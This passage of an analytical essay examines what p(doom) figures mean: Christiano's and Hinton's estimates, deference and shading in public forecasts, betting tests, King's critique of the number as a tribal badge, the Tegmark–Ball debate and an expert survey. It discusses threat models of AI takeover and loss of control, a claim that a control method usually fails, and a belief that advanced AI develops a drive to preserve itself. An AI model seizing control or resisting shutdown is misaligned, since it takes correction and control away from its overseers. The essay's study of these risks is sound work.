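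A participant in AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, met the same difficulty while helping to draw a probability tree for the arguments about doom. Each attempt to split a step into smaller ones raised questions such as what counts as a goal, or whether an AI that is merely indifferent to people is misaligned. The participant concluded that many branches of the tree looked like predictions but were really definitions, and proposed that doom should mean AI making dangerous conditions worsen faster than society can correct them. That definition is clear but very different, since it could be met while everyone was still alive. Someone who adopted it would have to give a new p(doom) without having learned anything new about AI.

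Combining several outcomes into one number also combines the dangers behind them. *Varieties of doom* imagines being asked in 1900 for a p(doom) from the greenhouse effect and answering 20%. The questioner replies that anyone who believes this must want to ban heavy industry until carbon dioxide can be removed from the air. Whether that follows depends on how fast the harm would come and what could be done about it along the way, and the 20% figure doesn't include that information.

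Definitions can't explain all the disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who differed about the danger and asked both sides about the same outcome, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put the probability at 20%, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

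### Saying which outcome

The simplest reply to the flattening objection is to name the outcome when giving the number. Even without a named outcome, a number is more informative than the word "worried", which could describe someone at 1% or someone at 90%. But a listener who hears only that Christiano's p(doom) is 50% might mistake it for his estimate of the chance that most people die, and so overestimate that chance by a factor of 2.5. Each of Christiano's three estimates is at least 2,000 times LeCun's, so the two men disagree whichever of Christiano's definitions is used.

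This defence works less well for some other combinations of beliefs. Somebody might be nearly sure both that AI systems will end up running the world and that they will treat people well. That person's p(doom) could be close to 0 or close to 100%, depending on whether a benign takeover counts as doom, so the number would be useless without a definition.

Christiano now usually names the outcome and the period. When he joined OpenAI's non-profit board on 9 September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gave the numbers to convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and did not claim to have a model that could produce precise estimates. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so his estimates imply a higher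 risk in the second and third years, averaging about 6% a year.

By November he considered an AI takeover within a year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Takeover is nearly the same outcome as irreversible loss of control, and both estimates cover one year, so his worry had apparently grown. One of his reasons, Constantin reports, was that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Some of the increase could have another cause, since the September figure took other people's opinions into account and he may not have made that adjustment on a podcast. Neither number is comparable with his 22% from 2023, which had no time limit.

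That podcast also included an estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. The episode page, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), describes this as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government, which is a claim only about what it could do. The one in three assumes that the industry doesn't slow down, but the 10% doesn't make that assumption, so dividing 10% by 33% doesn't show that such an AI would take over about three times in ten.

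The press coverage in November was mostly more careful than in 2023. Constantin's headline included both the outcome and the period. The full headline of EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) also included the condition that AI labs fail to take proactive steps. Futurism was less careful. Christiano had told an audience in Toronto that building AI as quickly as possible would mean "something like a coin flip" on a takeover. He also saw a 20% chance that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved, or unable to live normally because of collateral damage. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (2026), quoted both remarks in full, but opened the article by saying that a coin toss was perhaps the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". This opening combined the probability from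 the first remark with the period from the second, and dropped the condition.

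## Geoffrey Hinton's two figures: what people believe and what they say

Geoffrey Hinton has given two figures for the same outcome, unlike Paul Christiano, whose figures differ because they are for different outcomes. In a question-and-answer session posted online on 27 June 2024 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk from AI was above 50%. He said he doesn't say that "because there are other people who think it's less", and that a plausible figure, taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, was "sort of 10 to 20%".

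Hinton's lower figure became the famous one. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives it without the higher one, as a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades. Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) instead describes it as the chance that AI causes "societal collapse".

On 9 September 2026 the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about an Anthropic researcher's statement that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Hinton replied that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026), but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), by the economist Tim Harford, quotes the second remark with approval. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Business Insider, Hinton also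 said that a figure of 1% would be silly.

These remarks are compatible. Someone can have no idea whether a large jar holds 400 sweets or 700 and still be sure that it holds more than 20. But the remarks are weak evidence of whether Hinton had changed his mind since 2024. The 10% came from the BBC's question, and he only had to say whether it was reasonable. He may have been speaking for himself or, as before, for everybody he knew.

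### Two honest answers

An independent impression is what someone would believe from their own reasoning alone. An all-things-considered view is what they believe after adjusting for the opinions of others. A doctor might look at a scan and think it 60% likely to show a tumour, while two equally experienced colleagues see nothing wrong. The doctor still can't think what else the shadow could be, but knows the colleagues are right just as often, and tells the patient 25%. Both figures are honest, but the 25% is the one to use in deciding whether to operate.

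Hinton didn't explain how he got from above 50% to 10–20%. If his own view was 50%, and the people he was deferring to averaged 5% (the median in the big 2023 survey of AI researchers), then to reach 15% he would have given his own view 22% of the weight and theirs 78%. That much deference isn't absurd, even for a winner of the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize, because prizes for building neural networks don't show that the winner can foresee what superhuman ones would do. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, thinks the risk is negligible.

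It is hard to know how far to defer. If other people are as well informed as you are, you shouldn't trust an argument more just because it is yours. But a specialist who defers to the whole field is also deferring to experts who know little about AI safety, and those experts tend to be the least worried. An all-things-considered view also doesn't have to be an average of opinions. One LessWrong commenter bases theirs partly on historical comparisons, such as what happened to the Neanderthals when they met modern humans.

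Hinton may also have been hiding his real estimate. People use phrases like "actually think" and "don't say that" when they are hiding something. If he still believed 50% after considering everyone's opinion, he gave the 10–20% figure out of tact and didn't believe it. The rest of his answer suggests that he was deferring to other people's judgement, because he called the lower range plausible and explained where it came from, and someone determined to hide the 50% figure would be unlikely to state it on camera. Still, the only evidence about his reasons is his own account of them.

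### What deference does to an average

Deferring may be sensible for each person and still mislead anyone who pools the results. Suppose that three people have their own views about the risk and speak in turn. Each later speaker reports the average of their own view and the mean of what they have heard so far:

| Speaker | Own view | Mean of what they have heard | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
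| Ann | 50% | – | 50% |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | (10 + 50) / 2 = 30% |
| Cat | 10% | (50 + 30) / 2 = 40% | (10 + 40) / 2 = 25% |
| Mean of all three | 23% | | 35% |

The average has risen from 23% to 35%, although nobody has lied or learned anything new about AI. Ann's view makes up all of her own report, half of Ben's and three eighths of Cat's, so it has 62.5% of the weight in the final average instead of an equal third.

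If Ann speaks last, the reports are 10%, 10% and 30%, and their average is 17% instead of 35%, though nobody's own view has changed. The reports are also closer together than the views behind them. Ann's own view is five times Cat's, but when Ann speaks first, her report is only twice Cat's. A newcomer could easily think that three people had reached similar conclusions separately, and anyone who hears the newcomer repeat the average will be counting Ann's view yet again.

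Most of the people who first raised the subject of AI catastrophe were alarmed about it, which may have pushed later estimates up. Hinton's acquaintances brought his estimate down. Nobody knows which effect is larger overall.

Anyone averaging estimates can avoid counting the same opinion twice by collecting independent impressions and adjusting for other people's opinions once, at the end. One LessWrong writer says that in one sense their p(doom) is 100%, because they can't tell a concrete story of superintelligence going well without fudging it, and argues that an average should use this number. By the same reasoning, someone averaging experts should use Hinton's 50% or more, while someone who wants to know what Hinton would act on should use his 10–20%. Wikipedia's table lists and labels both of his figures, but doesn't make this distinction for any of its other 38 entries. It also lists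 Elon Musk at 10–20%, and a reader can't tell whether his figure is independent or partly counts the same opinion again.

### Saying less than one believes

Deference changes what a person believes. Shading is different, because the speaker believes one thing and says another.

By his own account, Hinton couldn't speak freely while he worked for Google. On 25 March 2023 CBS published an interview in which a journalist asked him to put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity. According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, Hinton laughed, said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", and then called it "not inconceivable". He resigned from Google six days later (Lambert, 2023, *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*). He told the *MIT Technology Review* that he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business,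 and said, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that" (also quoted in Fortune, 2023).

He may not have been holding back a number. The interviewer had told him he could laugh the question off, and his views were changing quickly that spring. Long after leaving Google, he still began another answer to CBS by placing the risk between 1% and 99%. According to Fortune, he then gave 10–20% for AI taking control and called it a wild guess.

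The more common explanation for low public figures is that people are afraid of seeming extreme. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, the institute's president, urges people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often". He argues that listeners tend to adopt a speaker's attitude, so they are more likely to take extinction seriously if you present it as an obvious and serious threat than if you present it as a shameful thing to believe. According to a reader's summary, Soares also suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort at disagreeing with the consensus for evidence that the audience would react badly.

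Readers disagreed about how common this is. One couldn't think of anyone who holds back from elected officials for such a reason. Another found that very implausible, because people rarely speak with conviction when the stakes feel high. A third admitted they had sometimes been more cautious about their views than they now wished, partly because others had advised it. This is the best evidence, since it concerns the writer's own conduct, but it doesn't include a figure.

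The AI company Conjecture, whose head Connor Leahy gives a p(doom) above 90%, had made a harsher complaint in an October 2023 post called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". The follow-up, "on lies and liars", complains about readers who replied that lies of omission aren't lies. One of these readers pointed out that witnesses in court must swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, which would be unnecessary if omissions already counted as lying.

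Someone who believes p(doom) is 50% after considering everything, but says 15%, has lied. If they say only that the risk is serious, they have left out their estimate, and listeners will supply their own. Hinton's 10–20% isn't a lie if it is what he believes overall, but it would mislead a listener who wanted to know how strong the arguments seem to him.

Reports that other people shade their public views are more common than admissions of doing so. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully for the press in order to sound reasonable, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. (凤凰网, which quotes the post, wrongly credits Coxon with Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" estimate.) An insider's report is better evidence than an outsider's guess, but in the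 quoted passage Coxon names nobody and gives no private figures to compare with the public ones. Someone whose p(doom) is 5% could also be frightened in private and measured in public without misstating anything.

### Saying more than one believes

Tim Tyler suspected as early as 2010 that organisations exaggerated doom to raise money. Critics of the September 2026 warnings from Anthropic staff called them marketing, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has suggested some of the talk of doom is meant to drum up business for the cybersecurity industry, Scribner reports.

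Harford says people make predictions for several reasons that have little to do with accuracy, including to start a conversation, get attention and build a reputation. Roger Babson, an economic forecaster of the early 20th century, tried to apply Isaac Newton's ideas to the economy. His method didn't work especially well, but he benefited from advertising the forecasts that came true. Someone who predicts extinction can't do the same, because nobody would be alive to see the advertising, but they can still get attention immediately.

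These motives are imputed. If someone could gain by exaggerating, that is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that they exaggerated. The same argument can be made against nearly anyone. Huang called Hinton's figure "not grounded on science", but Huang's company sells the chips on which AI companies train their models, and it would probably lose sales if governments took the figure seriously enough to slow those companies down.

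Better evidence of exaggeration would be a private remark or document in which someone gives a lower figure than in public. Hinton's known gap is in the opposite direction. He has mostly used the 10–20% range, although a risk above 50% would be more newsworthy. A skeptic could reply that the lower range might suit a campaigner better, because it is alarming enough for a headline and easier to believe. Nothing Hinton has said supports this, but his public statements alone can't rule it out.

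### Declining to give a number

Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, whom Wikipedia lists at "more than 0%", may have no figure, may not want theirs in a headline, or may dislike the question. The head of an AI company has an obvious reason to avoid giving a percentage, since a low one might seem complacent and a high one invites people to ask why the company carries on. But this motive is also a guess, and Dario Amodei, who also runs an AI company, has given a figure of 25%.

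Jan Leike's range of 10–90% is more informative than it sounds, because it rules out being confident either way. He may expect his estimate to change a lot as he hears new arguments. But people have to make decisions before then, and someone with no reason to favour either end of the range would have to act as though the chance were about 50%, which few people would call a noncommittal view.

Hinton sometimes answers in words rather than numbers. In November 2026, Kennedy asked him whether AI could really exterminate mankind (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026). He said there was "a significant chance", which would fit either of his figures.

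### Forecasts that change the outcome

Hinton has described his warnings as a kind of alarm. "I decided to shout fire," he told an audience in Cambridge in 2023, according to Lambert. When he answered Huang in October 2026, he said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said that you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). For a warning like this, it hardly matters whether the chance is 10% or 20%, since you would stay off the bus either way.

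People have long made predictions to influence the listener. Harford retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* about an astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France. The astrologer had predicted a lady's death so accurately that the king decided to have him killed, but first asked him to foretell his own death. "I will die just three days before Your Majesty," he answered. The prediction saved his life, whether or not he believed it.

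A warning can also prevent the thing it warns of. Sundar Pichai relied on this when he told Lex Fridman that a high risk would itself push people to respond. To see how it could work, suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if nobody worries, and that a published forecast of *p* leads people to cut that chance by a fraction *p*:

actual risk = 0.5 × (1 − *p*)

In this example, a scientist who publishes a forecast of 50% lowers the risk to 25%, so the forecast is too high. A forecast of 25% lowers the risk only to 37.5%, so it is too low. The only accurate forecast is one third, because 0.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 1/3. But a forecast of 100% would do the most good, because it would remove the risk if people believed it. A speaker who cares more about survival than accuracy therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and listeners who realise this have a reason to discount what they hear.

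In some cases no single forecast can be accurate. Suppose governments act only on a forecast of 30% or more, and that acting cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. Any forecast of at least 30% then lowers the risk to 10%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 40%, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by giving two conditional probabilities, 40% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act.

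Pichai's argument could be self-defeating in a similar way. If everyone is reassured that humanity will respond in time, fewer people will be worried enough to respond. It also works only if the danger becomes obvious while there is still time to prevent it. Hinton partly agrees with Pichai. He told the BBC that countries would eventually cooperate to stop AI from replacing people, because they all want to survive, but he wondered whether they would act soon enough, 凤凰网 reports. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he said in the interview that Constantin describes.

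For most people this feedback is tiny. One LessWrong commenter guessed that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between anyone's best and worst choices, although another replied that many people's choices add up. The effect could be much larger for someone as famous as Hinton, whose warnings reach governments.

### The challenge to bet

Skeptics sometimes challenge people with a high p(doom) to bet on it, on the theory that people are more careful about what they say when money is involved. An ordinary bet won't work, because someone who bet on extinction and won couldn't collect. A prediction-market contract that pays out on extinction would sell for close to nothing even if every trader put the odds at 50%, so a low price wouldn't show that traders thought extinction was unlikely.

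The usual way around this is for the skeptic to pay first, so that the other person can spend the money before any catastrophe. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky's expected repayment is $200 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of doom by that date, which is less than the $100 he received only if *p* is above 50%.

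If the world survives the thirteen years, though, the bet amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Anyone who could get a lower rate from a bank would do better to borrow there, whatever their p(doom), since the bank couldn't collect after the end of the world either. Accepting the bet may therefore reflect a person's access to credit, or their wish to make a public point, more than their exact probability, and turning it down doesn't show that they were insincere. The skeptic also has to trust that someone who expects the world to end will keep enough money to pay if it doesn't.

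The test is even weaker for a figure like 10% within a decade. Someone who believes it should be willing to repay about $111 for every $100 borrowed, on top of ordinary interest, because they see a one in ten chance of never having to repay. Spread over ten years, that is only about 1% a year, which is small next to people's other reasons for borrowing. Such a person would also be foolish to stop saving for a pension, because AI would still leave a 90% chance of needing one.

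Bets on smaller events do pay out, such as a bet on whether AI will cause a billion pounds' worth of damage by a given date. Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast disasters of that size and larger, partly because people can check the forecasts of the smaller disasters and may learn something from them about the larger risks. But a bettor could expect several such disasters and still think extinction very unlikely, for instance because each one would frighten people into taking precautions.

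### Anonymous and public answers

Researchers could test more directly whether experts adjust the figures they give in public by asking a group of AI experts for their p(doom) and telling a random half that their names would appear next to their answers. The anonymous figures should be higher than the named ones if experts mainly fear seeming extreme, and lower if they are exaggerating for attention. No such comparison appears to exist.

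The nearest substitute is to compare Wikipedia's table with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which didn't publish answers under people's names. With each range counted at its midpoint and Altman and Hassabis left out, the median in the table is 20%, compared with 5% in the survey. Exaggeration in public might explain the gap, but the gap could also exist if everyone in both groups had said exactly what they believed. The groups are made up of different people who answered different questions, and many of those in the table are there because they have warned about AI, which people who think catastrophe unlikely have less reason to do.

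## Isaac King's complaint and Doom Debates: the number as a group badge

People also use p(doom) figures to show which side they are on. Isaac King, who wants to slow AGI down "before it kills us all", complained about this in the January 2024 post *Stop talking about p(doom)*. In what King calls "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, King argues that the phrase does harm and that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe should drop it.

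### King's four complaints

King begins with the ambiguity of p(doom), which Paul Christiano's three estimates illustrate, and points out that each meaning has its own cruxes. One person may give a low figure because they think today's chatbots can never lead to AGI, and another because they think superintelligence will be easy to control. An argument that changed the first person's mind might not change the second's.

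King also complains that p(doom) is poor rhetoric. He says people worried about AI are right to avoid manipulative tactics but can't ignore how audiences judge a speaker. He thinks audiences care more about charisma and familiar language than about accuracy.

King also thinks that many listeners are hostile to numbers. Accelerationists often reply that a p(doom) is made up and meaningless. When someone explains subjective probability to them, King says, they may end up rejecting probability theory altogether, or accepting it only for events where they already have a hunch about the odds. King argues that most people find it weird to state explicit probabilities and weird to think that AI might kill everyone, so a listener who meets both ideas at once will link them and reject both. Campaigners persuaded the world to worry about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without making the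 public argument depend on a probability. Climate campaigners do use a number, 1.5°C, but it is a temperature, which people can understand without accepting a theory of belief. King suggests getting people used to probabilities on harmless subjects first, such as "60% I'll go to the party tonight", and telling a general audience simply that AI is risky.

King's last complaint is that p(doom) has become a tribal "shibboleth", after the word that soldiers in the Book of Judges used to identify enemies, who couldn't pronounce it. People who worry about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses the phrase. Their opponents answer with "doomer", a label King expects to be more persuasive than any complicated philosophical argument. Once the public sees doomers as a single group, it can dismiss them all for one member's bad argument. A high figure also helps people fit in with others who worry about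 AI, which makes it harder to tell what they really believe. King recalls a Twitter joke, but couldn't find it again, that a p(doom) that is too low can now get you barred from the "EA cuddle pile". EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and overlaps heavily with the rationalists.

### What the commenters said

One commenter thought King had misunderstood what public debates are for, since hardly anyone admits defeat in front of an audience, because it is embarrassing, but onlookers can quietly change their minds. If so, it doesn't matter that accelerationists reject the numbers. King agreed about the onlookers but thought the same advice applied to persuading them, since they would dismiss anyone who sounds more confident than is justified. Neither had evidence of how onlookers react.

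The same commenter thought that saying "it's risky" would only invite the reply that every technology is risky and we are still here, and saw no way to answer that without probabilities. King replied that the other side would then have raised the subject of probability, so the worried person wouldn't seem to be forcing it on them.

The most serious objection came from a commenter who wrote that believing AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone is "1000x stronger" as a shibboleth than any phrase, and much easier to mock. King answered that most people react more to phrases than to ideas, so someone who speaks well of eugenics will be hated, while someone who speaks well of embryo selection may get a hearing. King also rejects the label "effective altruist" because of the movement's association with atheism, despite agreeing with many of its members about AI. That shows that a label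 can put off someone who accepts the belief, but not that a new phrase would stay neutral for long once people noticed who was using it.

Another commenter invented a conversation in which two people use their p(doom) numbers to place each other in the wrong camp. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, because she thinks AI will probably take power from humanity permanently, though she doesn't expect it to kill us. Bob thinks such a loss of power is 95% likely, but he sees it as an acceptable consequence of progress and doesn't count it as doom, so he says 5%. Alice takes Bob for an optimist about what AI will do, and Bob thinks Alice is predicting mass death. Their forecasts are almost the same, but they never discuss their actual disagreement, which is about whether the outcome would be acceptable.

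### Zero, asteroids and strings of nines

If p(doom) figures are badges, this should be most obvious at the extremes, where they are hardest to justify as estimates. Marc Andreessen gives a reason for his 0%. In a 7,000-word essay in June 2023, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" because, he argued, a machine is no more alive than a toaster (AIwire, *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). He wrote the essay because he thought the world had become hysterical about AI, according to Shin's *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023).

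Taken literally, though, a probability of zero is a very odd belief. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence:

P(doom | evidence) = P(evidence | doom) × P(doom) / P(evidence)

If P(doom) is 0, Bayes' rule leaves it at 0 whatever the evidence. Someone who really held this view would have to keep it even while an AI catastrophe was under way. Andreessen more likely means that the question is silly.

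His 0% also fits the side he has publicly taken. In November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Andreessen posted "E/acc!", short for effective accelerationism, a play on effective altruism. According to Fortune (2023), the post confirmed that he saw the matter as accelerationists against doomers. By June 2026 he was one of the US president's science and technology advisers, and the Washington think tank CSIS interviewed him about productivity, regulation and who bears the costs of AI for a podcast episode called *Beyond P(doom)*. The title, presumably chosen by CSIS, suggests that serious people have finished with p(doom).

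Yann LeCun's figure of under 0.01% (TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*) and his comparison with an asteroid are different estimates. Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice* puts existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century, which is a hundredth of 0.01%. In September 2026 LeCun called any figure a wild guess, but said doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026)). That is a much looser limit, since most people think a nuclear war is far more likely than a giant asteroid. All of these remarks could be true together, and he may not have meant any of them as a calculation, but in each he made it clear that he finds the fear absurd.

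At the other end, Roman Yampolskiy has put P(doom) at 99.9%, 99.99% and 99.999999%. These figures imply that the chance of escaping doom is one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. To move from even odds to 99.999999%, he would need evidence 100 million times more likely if doom is coming than if it isn't. Even someone with an apparent proof that AI can't be controlled should allow more than a one in 100 million chance that the proof contains a mistake.

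The extra nines also make no practical difference, since anyone who believed even 99.9% would already want to stop. Yampolskiy does want to stop. His near-certainty assumes that development goes ahead, and he thinks the only way out is not to build such AI, as Windows Central's *AI safety researcher warns there's a 99.999999% probability AI will end humanity* explains. The outcomes he predicts are also broader than extinction. Business Insider lists three: everyone dies, everyone suffers and wishes they were dead, or people lose their purpose because AI does every job better. If his figure covers all three, it includes a future without work that some people would welcome.

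Yampolskiy announced the estimate with his longest string of nines in a post that linked to a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. The list ranks people's estimates alongside the odds of other dangers. Dario Amodei's is near the risk of one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and LeCun's is almost at the bottom, just above the yearly risk of a shark attack. An invitation to join appears below the ranking. It begins "However high your p(doom) is", so the group doesn't exclude people with low estimates, but readers reach it after seeing everyone ranked from most to least worried.

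Skeptics can also signal which camp they belong to by refusing to answer. The accelerationists King describes do this when they call the number meaningless. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls p(doom) a "pseudo-scientific" way of saying how strongly people believe something. A refusal need not be tribal, because there are serious arguments that nobody has grounds for such a figure. But where only one camp habitually asks the question, declining tends to place the speaker in the other camp, whatever the reason.

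### Whom to ignore

A badge does more harm if people use it to decide whom to listen to. King complains that the word "doomer" lets people dismiss everyone with a high figure at once. Some people who are worried about AI dismiss those with low figures in the same way. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a LessWrong post whose author puts doom at about 80%, says that someone who gives a figure under 1% probably doesn't know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, gave 70% in a 2023 remark quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, and in the same sentence commented on people with far lower figures.

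A post on the Effective Altruism Forum said that p(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on whom you ask, and described 10–20% as among the lowest estimates in serious circles. The median answer in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, so at least half of the respondents would fall outside what the post treated as the range of serious opinion. Readers voted the post down, and one commenter suggested they did so because the range left out so many people.

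Dismissing people by their number is partly defensible, because nobody has time to listen to everyone and an extreme figure from a stranger is some evidence of careless thinking. But if a group treats a low figure as proof that someone hasn't understood the arguments, it rules out informed disagreement and will never hear from the skeptics best able to show where it is wrong. Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show Doom Debates, wrote in a LessWrong comment that guests' policy arguments often depend on whether their p(doom) is "in the galaxy of saneness". Another user replied that sanity is a property of how people form their beliefs, not of the beliefs themselves.

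### One important bit

In the same comment, Shapira gave the best short defence of asking. More than a third of his guests don't accept that the chance of extinction is somewhere between 10% and 90%. They either get stuck on whether such a probability means anything, or give a figure like 0.1%, which Shapira considers crazy. He conceded that if most people did accept that range, p(doom) would be just a "dumb meme", and arguing over whether 30% or 70% was better would waste a debate.

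So the answer may carry only about one bit of information, he said, but it is a "high-order bit". A bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a third of guests fell outside the range, learning whether a particular guest did would give you 0.92 bits, so his estimate is about right. The high-order bit of a number is its leading digit, like the 7 in 7,342, which is the one to learn if you can learn only one.

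This defence holds even if nobody can estimate p(doom) precisely. One of King's commenters argued that such figures are accurate only to within a factor of ten, which would make nearly all of them meaningless. Another replied that the factor should apply to the odds. An estimate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, could then mean odds between 1 to 90 and 10 to 9, or roughly 1% to 50%. That range is far too wide to separate 20% from 40%, but someone at 10% still clearly disagrees with someone at 0.01%.

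### Tegmark against Ball

Shapira's example is *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a Doom Debates episode released on 21 November 2025. Tegmark is an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The institute had just called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed the ban. After they had debated regulation for more than an hour, Shapira suggested that their real disagreement might be about what would happen if governments did little more, and asked for their p(doom).

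Ball asked whether doom meant extinction. Shapira said it meant extinction or something on that scale, such as half of humanity dying and the rest going back to living in caves. Tegmark asked whether a permanent *1984* would count. Ball then defined doom as AI systems taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people, and put the chance at "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark said the chance of losing control was definitely over 90% if companies could go on legally launching superintelligence with no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, to stop them. He and three students had calculated that a popular method for controlling such systems would fail 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. Shapira summed up the two positions as "0.1% versus 90%".

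This rounded Ball's figure up tenfold and put answers to two different questions side by side. Tegmark's outcome includes futures in which AI is in charge and most people live, and his figure assumes no regulation. He later said he was quite optimistic, because he doubted China would allow a race to build something that could overthrow its government. His unconditional p(doom) could therefore be well below 90%.

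The question also brought out a real disagreement almost at once. Ball said that if a model seemed likely to overthrow the US government, he didn't believe any of the leading companies would release it. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have released it either if they had known. They disagreed about whether a company would recognise the danger in time, which is a much better subject for debate than the gap between 0.01% and 90%.

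Shapira concluded that the two men's policies were "totally downstream" of their numbers, and that if they agreed on 25% or 40% they would propose very similar things. Suppose, for example, that licensing AI would halve the chance of doom but add one percentage point to the chance of an equally terrible tyranny. If the chance of doom is 90%, licensing removes 45 points of risk and is well worth the added risk of tyranny, but if it is 0.01%, licensing removes only 0.005 points and does more harm than good. Ball himself said that he opposed a ban partly because he put a lower probability on the dangers that worried Tegmark.

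But Ball had other reasons, which would still apply if his p(doom) were 25%. He thought that a legal definition of superintelligence would outlaw useful systems, and that regulators would block good models to protect existing jobs. His nightmare was a tyranny in which a small group controls the tools of violence and most people have little power. He called something like this "very likely" and said that licensing would make it substantially likelier. In the example above, halving a 25% risk removes 12.5 points. If Ball thought that licensing added 15 points to the risk of tyranny, he would still oppose it, even with the same p(doom) as Tegmark. Views on policy may also influence p(doom), if people who distrust regulators are slower to believe in dangers that only a regulator could prevent.

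Ball, at least, wasn't using zero as a badge. "If you're being intellectually honest, you can't say zero," he told Tegmark.

### Choosing what to discuss next

*In partial defence of p(doom)* proposes a more modest use for the question. If someone who builds AI at a leading company gives a figure under 1%, the author will talk about why the situation is dangerous, but can skip that if the figure is 80% and discuss what a person in that job ought to do. The question also leads naturally to "why?", and a Nobel laureate's high estimate gives a newcomer a reason to look at the arguments. The author doesn't think it useful for two people who already know the basics to swap numbers, and thinks they should discuss how the world might survive instead.

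The figure can be very rough for this purpose, because a mistake wastes a few minutes and the other person can correct it. So King's worry about ambiguity matters less in a private conversation than in a headline. It still applies, though, because someone like Bob, with his 5%, would get a lecture about a danger he already accepts.

The post's author defends the question, but also admits that p(doom) has bad side effects and recommends against spreading the phrase. One side effect, which resembles the tribalism King describes, is that people may report the number they expect their friends to respect. The author calls this a Keynesian beauty contest. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose, so each tries to guess the popular taste instead of following their own. The author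 adds that people may become unwilling even to hold an unusual view once everyone can see what the accepted one is.

### A survey of 111 experts

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is the best available evidence on whether experts divide into camps. Field notes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with people calling each other "doomer" and "accelerationist". Despite its title, the survey reports no p(doom) figures from its respondents, so it can show how their beliefs are related but not how they use the number.

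Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a randomly assigned passage about AI.

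Their opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. The tool group wanted AGI sooner and knew less about AI safety.

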